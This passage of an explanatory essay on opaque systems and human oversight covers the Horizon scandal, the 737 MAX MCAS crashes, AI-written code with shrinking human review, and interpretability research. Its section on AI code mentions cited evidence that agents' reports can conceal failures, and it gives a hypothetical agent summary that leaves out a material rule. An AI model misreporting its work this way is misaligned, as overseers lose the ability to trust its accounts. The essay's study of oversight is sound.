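Horizon was opaque to subpostmasters mainly because the Post Office and Fujitsu kept its records from them. Fujitsu's engineers could diagnose many of the faults and had written them down. The case fits very well with Kroll's view that inscrutability is a choice made by a system's owners. Learning to program would have done little to help a subpostmaster who had no code to read, and even published code might not have shown which bug had affected a particular branch on a particular day. Giving an independent expert the error log and the branch's audit record would have helped far more.

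The Horizon case complicates the argument that understanding a system from the inside gives people control, because the people who understood Horizon best did not use that knowledge to protect the subpostmasters accused on the basis of its data. Such understanding was still needed, though. Comparing branches could show that Horizon was plausibly at fault, but it took Coyne's work on Fujitsu's technical records to show a court what had gone wrong. For most of the 2000s, the subpostmasters had nobody with that knowledge on their side.

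Unlike Benzon and the farmer with the broken hitch, who wanted to make a machine work again, the subpostmasters wanted to be able to say "I did not do that" and have somebody check. This kind of agency matters even to people with no interest in repairing anything, and it depends heavily on who decides the dispute. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, so subpostmasters who complained about Horizon were usually complaining to the organisation that was demanding money from them.

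Disclosure may help less when the evidence comes from AI. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that AI evidence is even harder to contest. Fujitsu's log could link a false shortfall to a fault that an engineer had described, but an AI developer may have no such entry to disclose.

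## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots supervising automation they had not been told about

On 29 October 2018, software that Boeing had not told the pilots about kept pushing down the nose of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX. The two pilots had eleven minutes to work out what was wrong, far less than the months or years subpostmasters had with Horizon. They never identified the cause, and all 189 people on board died when the aircraft hit the sea near Jakarta. Less than five months later, after Boeing had sent airlines a warning, the same software activated on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

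### What the software did

Boeing added the software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests and analysis showed that these engines would probably make the controls feel too light when the nose was high. Regulators do not allow controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, because a pilot could easily pull back too far. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch to it.

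MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabiliser's rear edge. They can also tilt the whole stabiliser, which is called trimming, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column. They trim with thumb switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor, or by hand with a wheel beside each seat. MCAS used the same electric motor. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed too large an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

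The sensor is a small vane on the side of the nose. The MAX has two, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when flight tests showed that MCAS needed more at low speeds. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could move it fully nose-down. Pilots could stop MCAS with the thumb switches, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim on a 737, but it did not interrupt MCAS.

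### Why the manuals left it out

In March 2016 Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and from the list of differences between the MAX and older 737s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots would not encounter it in normal flight. If it malfunctioned, they could follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser and flip two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor.

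Leaving some details out of the manual makes some sense, since a manual that described every routine in an aircraft's computers would be useless in an emergency. But Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the malfunction from its effects and start to correct it within about three seconds.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. The test pilots also did not face the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that pilots would counter each with trim.

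Boeing therefore rated an unwanted activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". KNKT concluded that a higher rating should have ruled out relying on a single sensor. It also found that Boeing had not updated a main safety document after raising the limit, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. Boeing's staff had the inside understanding that the pilots lacked, but they never tested the combination the crews faced, which was the single sensor, the higher limit and the five-second restart.

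### Diagnosis in eleven minutes

Mechanics had replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left vane the day before the crash. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. The MAX should have displayed an alert when its two vanes disagreed by 10 degrees or more, but because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

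As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, began to operate. It continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. The first officer asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. Neither answer could show which pilot's display was right, because the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft itself and the speed was over the ground, not through the air.

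The nose first dropped when the pilots retracted the flaps. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, although neither pilot could have known that. About two and a half minutes later, the pilots retracted the flaps again. Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up.

Several explanations fitted part of what the pilots saw and felt.

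| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft was close to a stall | The stick shaker was operating | The nose was fairly level and the speed was high |
| The speed displays were wrong | The two displays disagreed | This alone would not push the nose down |
| The trim motor was running away | The nose kept dropping and the column became heavy | The motor stopped when the captain trimmed, then started again |
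| A faulty vane was setting off automatic trim | All of the above | None, but the pilots did not know that MCAS existed |

The captain chose the second explanation and asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer had trouble finding it and began reading it almost four minutes after the captain's first request. The checklist required the pilots to compare their speed displays once the aircraft was steady, which it never was. It also required them to distrust any reading off by more than 20 knots, but their displays were about 15 knots apart.

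The third explanation would have led them to the cutout switches. But a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS stopped and started. 737 pilots were also used to another system that trims the aircraft automatically, and the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheels.

The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning that he had been trimming constantly. The captain had kept the aircraft under control by holding the stabiliser above 5 on its scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. It was at 5.4 just before the last minute of the flight.

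| Local time | Trim input | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (about 46 kg) of force, but his trim inputs were too short. According to his training records, he had previously had difficulty with aircraft handling and checklists. KNKT lists the crew's performance among the contributing factors, along with the design, the missing guidance and the faulty vane.

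### The crew who found the switches

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same faulty vane. The captain on that flight had discussed the new vane with an engineer before leaving. When the warnings began, he had the first officer fly, then compared both pilots' displays with a standby instrument and concluded that his own were wrong. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was descending. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, treated this as a runaway and flipped the cutout switches.

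The crew reached this point after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations. A few minutes later the captain turned the motor back on, the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, and he switched the motor off again. This tested his diagnosis, as Benzon had tested his by reseating a chip, but the captain's result was much clearer. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

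They did this without knowing that MCAS existed, so understanding the system from the inside was not strictly necessary. But they had a third pilot with them, their captain was free to look around, and they had a useful clue about the vane. KNKT believes knowing about MCAS would have improved a crew's chances. The pilots would not have needed to know much about it. If they had known that it worked only with the flaps retracted, they could have left the flaps out.

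The captain's discovery did not reach the next crew. In the maintenance log he reported the disagreeing displays and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the air lines that feed the speed and altitude instruments, tested the system and released the aircraft for flight. The captain also filed a safety report saying that the trim had run in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

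### Why the warning was not enough

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin about unwanted nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. It directed pilots to the runaway stabiliser checklist. A separate message to airlines on 11 November explained the system that produced the trim.

The Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches much sooner than the crew from Denpasar. Ethiopia's official *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) reconstructs the flight of 10 March 2019 from its recorders. Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stayed near 15. MCAS activated once the flaps were up. During the second activation, the captain trimmed the nose up for nine seconds, and the first officer then twice suggested cutting out the trim. They probably flipped the switches within 38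 seconds of the first activation.

But the stabiliser was still at 2.3, down from 4.6 before MCAS started. The switches stopped MCAS from moving it further, but they also disconnected the motor that the pilots needed to move it back. Holding the nose up now took an average force of 94 pounds. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft soon passed its maximum operating speed. An overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still warning of a stall, which usually comes from flying too slowly.

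The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that this was not working. Air presses harder on the stabiliser as speed increases, which can make the trim wheel too stiff to turn. After about two and a half minutes, the crew apparently switched the trim motor back on and made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1, and the aircraft went into a dive from which it did not recover.

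The pilots needed to trim the nose most of the way back up before disconnecting the motor. A note in Boeing's bulletin said they could do this but did not require it. The bulletin seems to have given the crew the right diagnosis without explaining clearly enough how to recover.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the Ethiopian finding that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by using existing procedures properly. The board published its comments itself because the Ethiopian investigators had left them out of their report (NTSB, 2022). A month later it raised more objections (NTSB, 2023). It had already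 complained that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance.

The Americans are probably right that reducing power and trimming for longer would have helped. But the pilots had to work this out in under three minutes, while pulling hard on the column and hearing contradictory warnings. A design is poor if it depends on pilots doing that after a single sensor fails, even if some crews would manage it.

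### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. These often include taking over when something goes wrong, which is the hardest part of the job.

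Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare operators for this. Their manual skills and their knowledge of how the process behaves fade without frequent use. Someone who has been controlling a plant by hand knows its present state and what it is likely to do next, while someone who has only been watching has to work this out after the alarm sounds. Bainbridge noted that some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The last of her ironies is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

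The MAX fits only part of this account. Boeing did leave pilots to deal with a failure its designers had not guarded against. But the pilots were unfamiliar with MCAS because Boeing had never told them about it, not because they were out of practice, so refresher flights alone would not have solved that problem.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. These agents may ask for approval so often that users, including programmers, stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper recommends rotating overseers and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. It is a position paper and some of its evidence about AI is preliminary, but researchers have tested pilots more directly.

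### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised them.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. With less automation to help them, they made more frequent and more serious mistakes in tracking their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. How well they kept these skills seemed to depend on how actively they followed what the automation was doing. The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over the years, so it is better evidence of where pilots are weak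 than of how much skill they have lost.

A larger study suggests that the result for hand-flying is too optimistic and that this skill also fades, at least when the flying has to be precise. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights and so get less practice, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

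The Lion Air captain's performance resembles the pattern in the first study. He could control the aircraft through 21 MCAS activations but could not work out what was causing them. However, one flight is not enough to show that automation had weakened his judgement. Without any information about MCAS, even a pilot in constant practice might have done no better.

### A second sensor or a better-informed pilot

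Flying became much safer during the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Better engines, navigation, air traffic control and training also contributed. Still, any harm from pilots losing skill has been small compared with the total gain in safety. Reducing automation to give pilots more practice could easily cause more deaths than it prevented.

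The redesign of MCAS is also a strong argument for fixing the machine before relying on its operator. The new software compares the two vanes and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. They differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian one, so MCAS would not have activated on either. The pilots would still have had a false stall warning and conflicting displays, but they would not have had to counter MCAS's trim commands. Identifying the faulty vane would require a third, but doing so matters less when the safe response is to leave MCAS off.

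Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation for each high reading and capped its strength so that pilots can overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes protect every crew, including tired and inexperienced ones, without pilots having to remember them. They required somebody to understand MCAS from the inside, but a few engineers and investigators could do that instead of thousands of pilots.

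Redesign is less useful against failures that nobody has foreseen. Boeing had wrongly considered the original MCAS safe, and the crew from Denpasar survived because they could still reason about an aircraft that was behaving strangely. Pilots need to know enough to do that, especially which parts of the aircraft automatic systems can move and how to stop those systems.

The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. When the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, it required the new software, a working alert for disagreeing vanes, changes to the trim system's wiring, and a sensor test and a test flight for each grounded aircraft. It also required revised checklists and pilot training on MCAS, including the simulator time that Boeing had designed the system to avoid.

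European regulators followed in January 2021 and also allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, the switch that cuts its power. KNKT's review of earlier stick-shaker incidents describes a crew who had already done this on their own initiative, about 40 minutes after take-off.

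## Code written by AI and what programmers still understand

The pilots of the 737 MAX did not know about MCAS, but Boeing's engineers knew why they had added it and could redesign it after the crashes. When AI writes a program, there may be nobody who understands it well enough to do the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. People at these companies can still read that code. How much they lose by not reading it depends on what programmers used to learn by writing code themselves.

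### Naur's theory of programming

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main thing programmers produce is their own understanding of a program, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it handles, why each part of the program is the way it is, and how best to change it to meet new needs. Naur held that the program's text and documentation cannot fully convey this theory.

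One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group of programmers set out to extend it. They had its full code, good documentation and advice from the group that had written it, but they still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already made possible. The original group saw the problem at once and could suggest simpler changes that fitted the design. Other programmers then kept adding to the compiler without that advice. About ten years later, its original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

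Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought a new team would usually do better to start again than to revive it from the text. That is too strong as a general rule, since the engineers at JPL repaired Voyager 1's computer without knowing why earlier teams had made some of their choices. But they only had to move code, whereas Naur was mostly concerned with people who have to change what a program does.

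He was writing about theories that people lose, but with AI-written code, there may never have been anyone who had the theory. A programmer may know what they asked for and see that the result works without knowing why the program works that way or what else it does.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, using a language called Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he did it. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and employs Sumner, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

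Sumner wanted to eliminate a type of fault that kept recurring. A program in Zig has to release each piece of memory once it no longer needs it. If it doesn't, it gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if it releases the same piece twice, it may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would release the same piece twice. Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust would take a small team a year, during which they would have to stop fixing and improving Bun.

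He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the roughly 1,400 remaining files. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far faster than anyone can read. The job took eleven days and added more than a million lines.

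| What needed checking | Who or what checked it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The translation guide | Claude and Sumner | Copies of Claude looked for mistakes and conflicts, and Sumner read it through |
| Each piece of new code | At least two copies of Claude | They looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning |
| Many kinds of memory mistake | Rust's compiler | It refused to compile code that broke its rules |
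| Bun's behaviour | Bun's existing tests | They made about a million separate checks |
| The translation process | Sumner | He read samples of output and changed Claude's instructions when something went wrong |

The reviewers found faults that the compiler had not reported. In one case, the new code compiled, but it handed a piece of memory to another component to release later, then released the memory itself immediately. The component would have kept using the released memory, then released it a second time.

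Sumner also asked for a translation that closely followed the old program's structure, so that his team could still maintain it. In Naur's terms, he was trying to keep the team's theory of the Zig version useful for the Rust one. The port is an unusually favourable case for AI-written code, because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do and people who understood it were still there.

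Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that Bun's tests missed many faults in the Zig version, so they cannot guarantee the quality of a million lines that no person has reviewed. Kelley leads the Zig project, which Bun was leaving, but the point about the tests is right. The compiler and the AI reviewers can catch some of the faults that the tests miss. However, Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", where the compiler cannot enforce all its rules, and Sumner postponed reducing these sections until after the release.

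By 19 July the Rust version of Bun seemed to be running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on millions of computers. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the installed program, along with a Bun version number that was not yet public. Such wide use should expose common faults quickly, though rare ones may take much longer to appear.

### Learning less with an assistant

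Sumner already understood Bun, but programmers who are new to a piece of software have to learn about it, and much of that learning used to come from writing code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when AI writes some of the code. They randomly assigned 52 programmers, half to work with an AI assistant and half without. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years.

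All of them used the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. The AI group also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding faults in Trio code, working out what code did and understanding the concepts behind it.

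The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The AI group took about 23 minutes to do the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But four people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did.

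The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which come closest to what an overseer of AI-written code has to do. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned by making mistakes and fixing them. The group without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for the AI group.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns.

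| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
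| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and finished a little sooner. But the 86% is the average of two people, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a pattern, so those who found Trio easier may have been more inclined to ask about concepts. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the quiz scores. Spending time with the code does not seem to help much unless people are also trying to understand it.

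*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) similarly distinguishes programmers who use AI in place of practice from those who use it to support practice. The two groups may produce the same work with AI but differ in what they can do without it. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, and the results suggest that supervised contests that ban AI select people who have used it to support their practice.

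Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour and tested people straight afterwards, so it cannot show the effects of working with AI for months. It also concerns people failing to acquire a skill, whereas Bainbridge was more worried about operators losing skills they already had. A programmer who will never use Trio again loses little by not learning it. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less participation than chat assistants do.

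### More code and less human review

Programmers can also learn about code by reviewing other people's. In many companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads and comments on it before the company accepts it. Programmers can produce pull requests much faster with AI, but their colleagues have no more time to review them than before.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of accepted pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, so its effect is hard to isolate.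 The paper's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the increase.

AI raised output by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022. In older codebases the gain was only 12%, which may have been due to chance. Naur would have expected old programs to be harder to change, since AI cannot find in the code what programmers never wrote down. But the newer codebases also use more modern technology, which could explain the difference just as well.

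The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company shifted much of the work to AI.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

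The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The records don't show whether reviewers read the code carefully or not at all before these silent approvals.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures, but He and colleagues say it cannot rule out a loss of quality. Reversals do not capture every defect, or code that works now but will be hard to change later. A change is also reversed only after someone notices a fault and traces it to that change, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

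Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects made fewer comments per line of code in the nine months to June 2026 than in early 2024. The study covered 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. In early 2024, reviewers made about four comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. In the later period, they made 1.4 per thousand lines on changes with traces of AI use (36% of the earlier rate) and 1.8 on other changes (46%).

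Most of this fall came from longer changes. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 for changes without traces of AI and about 770 for those with them. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers were commenting on a much smaller part of the code, but they still reviewed most changes. In June 2026, about 79% of changes without traces of AI received at least one human review, slightly more than in early 2024, compared with 71% of those with traces. Among accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, however, the share reviewed fell from about half to 20%.

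Comments are only a rough measure of attention, since a careful reader may find nothing to criticise. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI only when a tool had left a mark, such as its name in the record of a change. They found such marks in 17% of pull requests by spring 2026, so many of the "other" changes probably contain AI-written code too. Private code at the large AI companies may get more or less review than the code in these projects.

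Some staff at those companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said people were still reading the code about a generation of models ago, and now had no real choice but to ask one AI to read another's output. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal for auditing what staff understand. The remarks show that the habit has reached companies whose own products are at stake, but three people are too few to show how common it is.

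### What replaces reading, and what it misses

Programmers have stopped reading some code before without much harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern programming languages let people write more complex software than they could in assembly language. Few programmers now read the assembly code their compilers produce, and compiler errors are rare. But a compiler follows fixed rules, and the programmer has stated precisely what the program should do. A request in English leaves many decisions to the AI. The Bun port was closer to compiling than most AI programming is, because the Zig code had already settled most of those decisions.

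Tests, AI reviewers and short summaries could together replace much of what programmers used to get from reading code. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they reload the payment page, and the owner asks an AI agent to fix this. The agent makes the program ignore a payment if the same customer has paid the same amount in the previous ten minutes. A customer who buys two identical gift cards separately within ten minutes will now receive both but pay for only one.

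A test that reloads the payment page will pass, because the program charges the customer once. Another test could catch the mistake with the gift cards, but somebody has to think of it. An agent that overlooked this case when writing the code may well overlook it again when writing the tests. Tests can also miss faults that depend on unusual timing, as well as code that gives the right answers but is badly organized.

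An AI reviewer might detect that the rule is too broad, especially if it had the information that the shop sold gift cards. A reviewer given only the change, as Bun's was, might lack that information. Keeping the writer's reasoning from the reviewer, as Sumner did, makes the reviewer less likely to simply accept that reasoning, but does not help with blind spots that both have from their training. Shared blind spots are a particular risk when the two are copies of the same model.

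The agent might write in its summary that the change "prevents duplicate charges", which is true but leaves out the ten minutes. If the agent stated the rule, the owner could object without reading any code. But the owner depends on the agent to include the detail that matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

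Reading the code would not guarantee catching the mistake either. A tired programmer might overlook the ten-minute rule, while an AI reviewer with a good description of the business might flag it immediately. A person or tool has to compare the rule with how customers behave. Naur put this connection between a program and the world first among the things a programmer should be able to explain. For a task with a precise specification, such as a translation, the substitutes together may be good enough, and even better than a hurried human reviewer. They are weaker when the request itself is wrong, because the code, tests and summary can all match it.

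Chan and colleagues give other reasons why oversight might improve. AI agents leave much more detailed records of their work than people do, companies can monitor them continuously, and automating routine tasks could free researchers to spend more time checking. They also warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems needed to spot errors. At the company studied by He and colleagues, faster coding did not lead the typical reviewer to comment on more pull requests.

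### Using AI to understand old systems

AI can also help people understand code that they did not write or have forgotten. Before the Bun port, Sumner had Claude go through the fields in the program's data structures and trace how long the program needed each piece of memory. Zig does not require programmers to write this down, so a reader had to work it out from the code or ask someone who knew. Claude put the results in a table for the other copies of Claude to use, and people could read it too.

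Working with AI also gives programmers a reason to record what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. Developers also wrote down standards and background knowledge they had kept in their heads, because AI agents needed the guidance. Naur would have doubted that such notes could contain a whole theory, but even a partial record would help the next person who has to change the program.

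AI may have more trouble with reasons that nobody recorded. If a Voyager engineer asked an AI model why the probe's program contained an odd-looking precaution, the model could suggest a plausible purpose, but the engineer might be unable to tell whether the original programmers had that purpose in mind. The model would be more useful if it could find a memo in which they explained the precaution, but it could do so only if someone had written and kept one.

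## Looking inside a language model

A programmer who has lost track of AI-written code can still read it, but the model that wrote the code is much harder to read, even for the company that trained it. Anthropic has every parameter of Claude, and can record every calculation Claude makes and repeat it with one thing changed. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that AI companies do not understand how their own creations work. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an essay on research into the problem, quotes him calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

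### The engine and the model

Benzon, who repaired his Horizon using a circuit diagram, has also written about language models. He distinguishes the engine from the model, which people often treat as one thing. The engine is an ordinary computer program that programmers wrote to build the model from a large collection of text and then use it to produce new text. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the model consists of 175 billion parameters.

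Engineers understand the program that trains a language model about as well as they understand any other large program. It has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. This process explains how the parameters got their values, but not what they do together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare the problem to biology. The basic principles of evolution are simple, but knowing them isn't enough to understand how a liver works.

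A made-up model with two inputs and six parameters shows the difference. A bank uses it to decide when to block a payment card. The inputs are the number of payments the customer usually makes in a day and the number made today. The model works out two intermediate values, A and B, replaces either with zero if it is negative, and combines them into a score:

- A = 0.7 × usual − 0.7 × today
- B = 1.4 × today − 1.4 × usual
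- Score = 2 × A + 1 × B

The bank blocks the card if the score is 5 or more.

| Usual payments | Payments today | A | B | Score | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | Works |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | Blocked |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 7 | Blocked |

The customer in the last row, whose card stopped working on a quiet day, could ask for all six parameters and confirm on paper that the arithmetic is right, but "2 × 3.5 = 7" is not a reason for blocking a card. With some effort, the customer could discover that the score is always 1.4 times the gap between the two inputs, regardless of which is larger. That rule describes what the model does, but it doesn't explain why a quiet day should count as a sign of fraud.

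The reason may lie in the training data. Suppose the bank trained the model on records of stolen cards that included the days after the owners had noticed the theft and stopped using their cards. The model would then have learned to recognise customers who already knew about a fraud, which is useless for preventing one. Nobody could find this mistake by examining the six parameters alone.

A person can work through six parameters in an afternoon, but GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion for every word or part of a word it produces. Benzon also points out that a mechanic who opens the hood of a car knows the engine is supposed to turn the wheels, but a language model is supposed to produce language, and linguists still disagree about how language works.

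### Tracing an answer through the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the field's best-documented methods, which comes from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

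The researchers first record the model's internal activity. The model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which it passes through a series of layers. The layers contain units called neurons, and software can log how strongly every neuron responds at every word. This recording is more complete than any that neuroscientists have of a human brain.

The recording is hard to read because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses combinations of neurons for many of them. Suppose one neuron responds to Texas and trombones, and another to Texas and tax law. A researcher can't learn much from either neuron alone, but if both respond, the text is probably about Texas.

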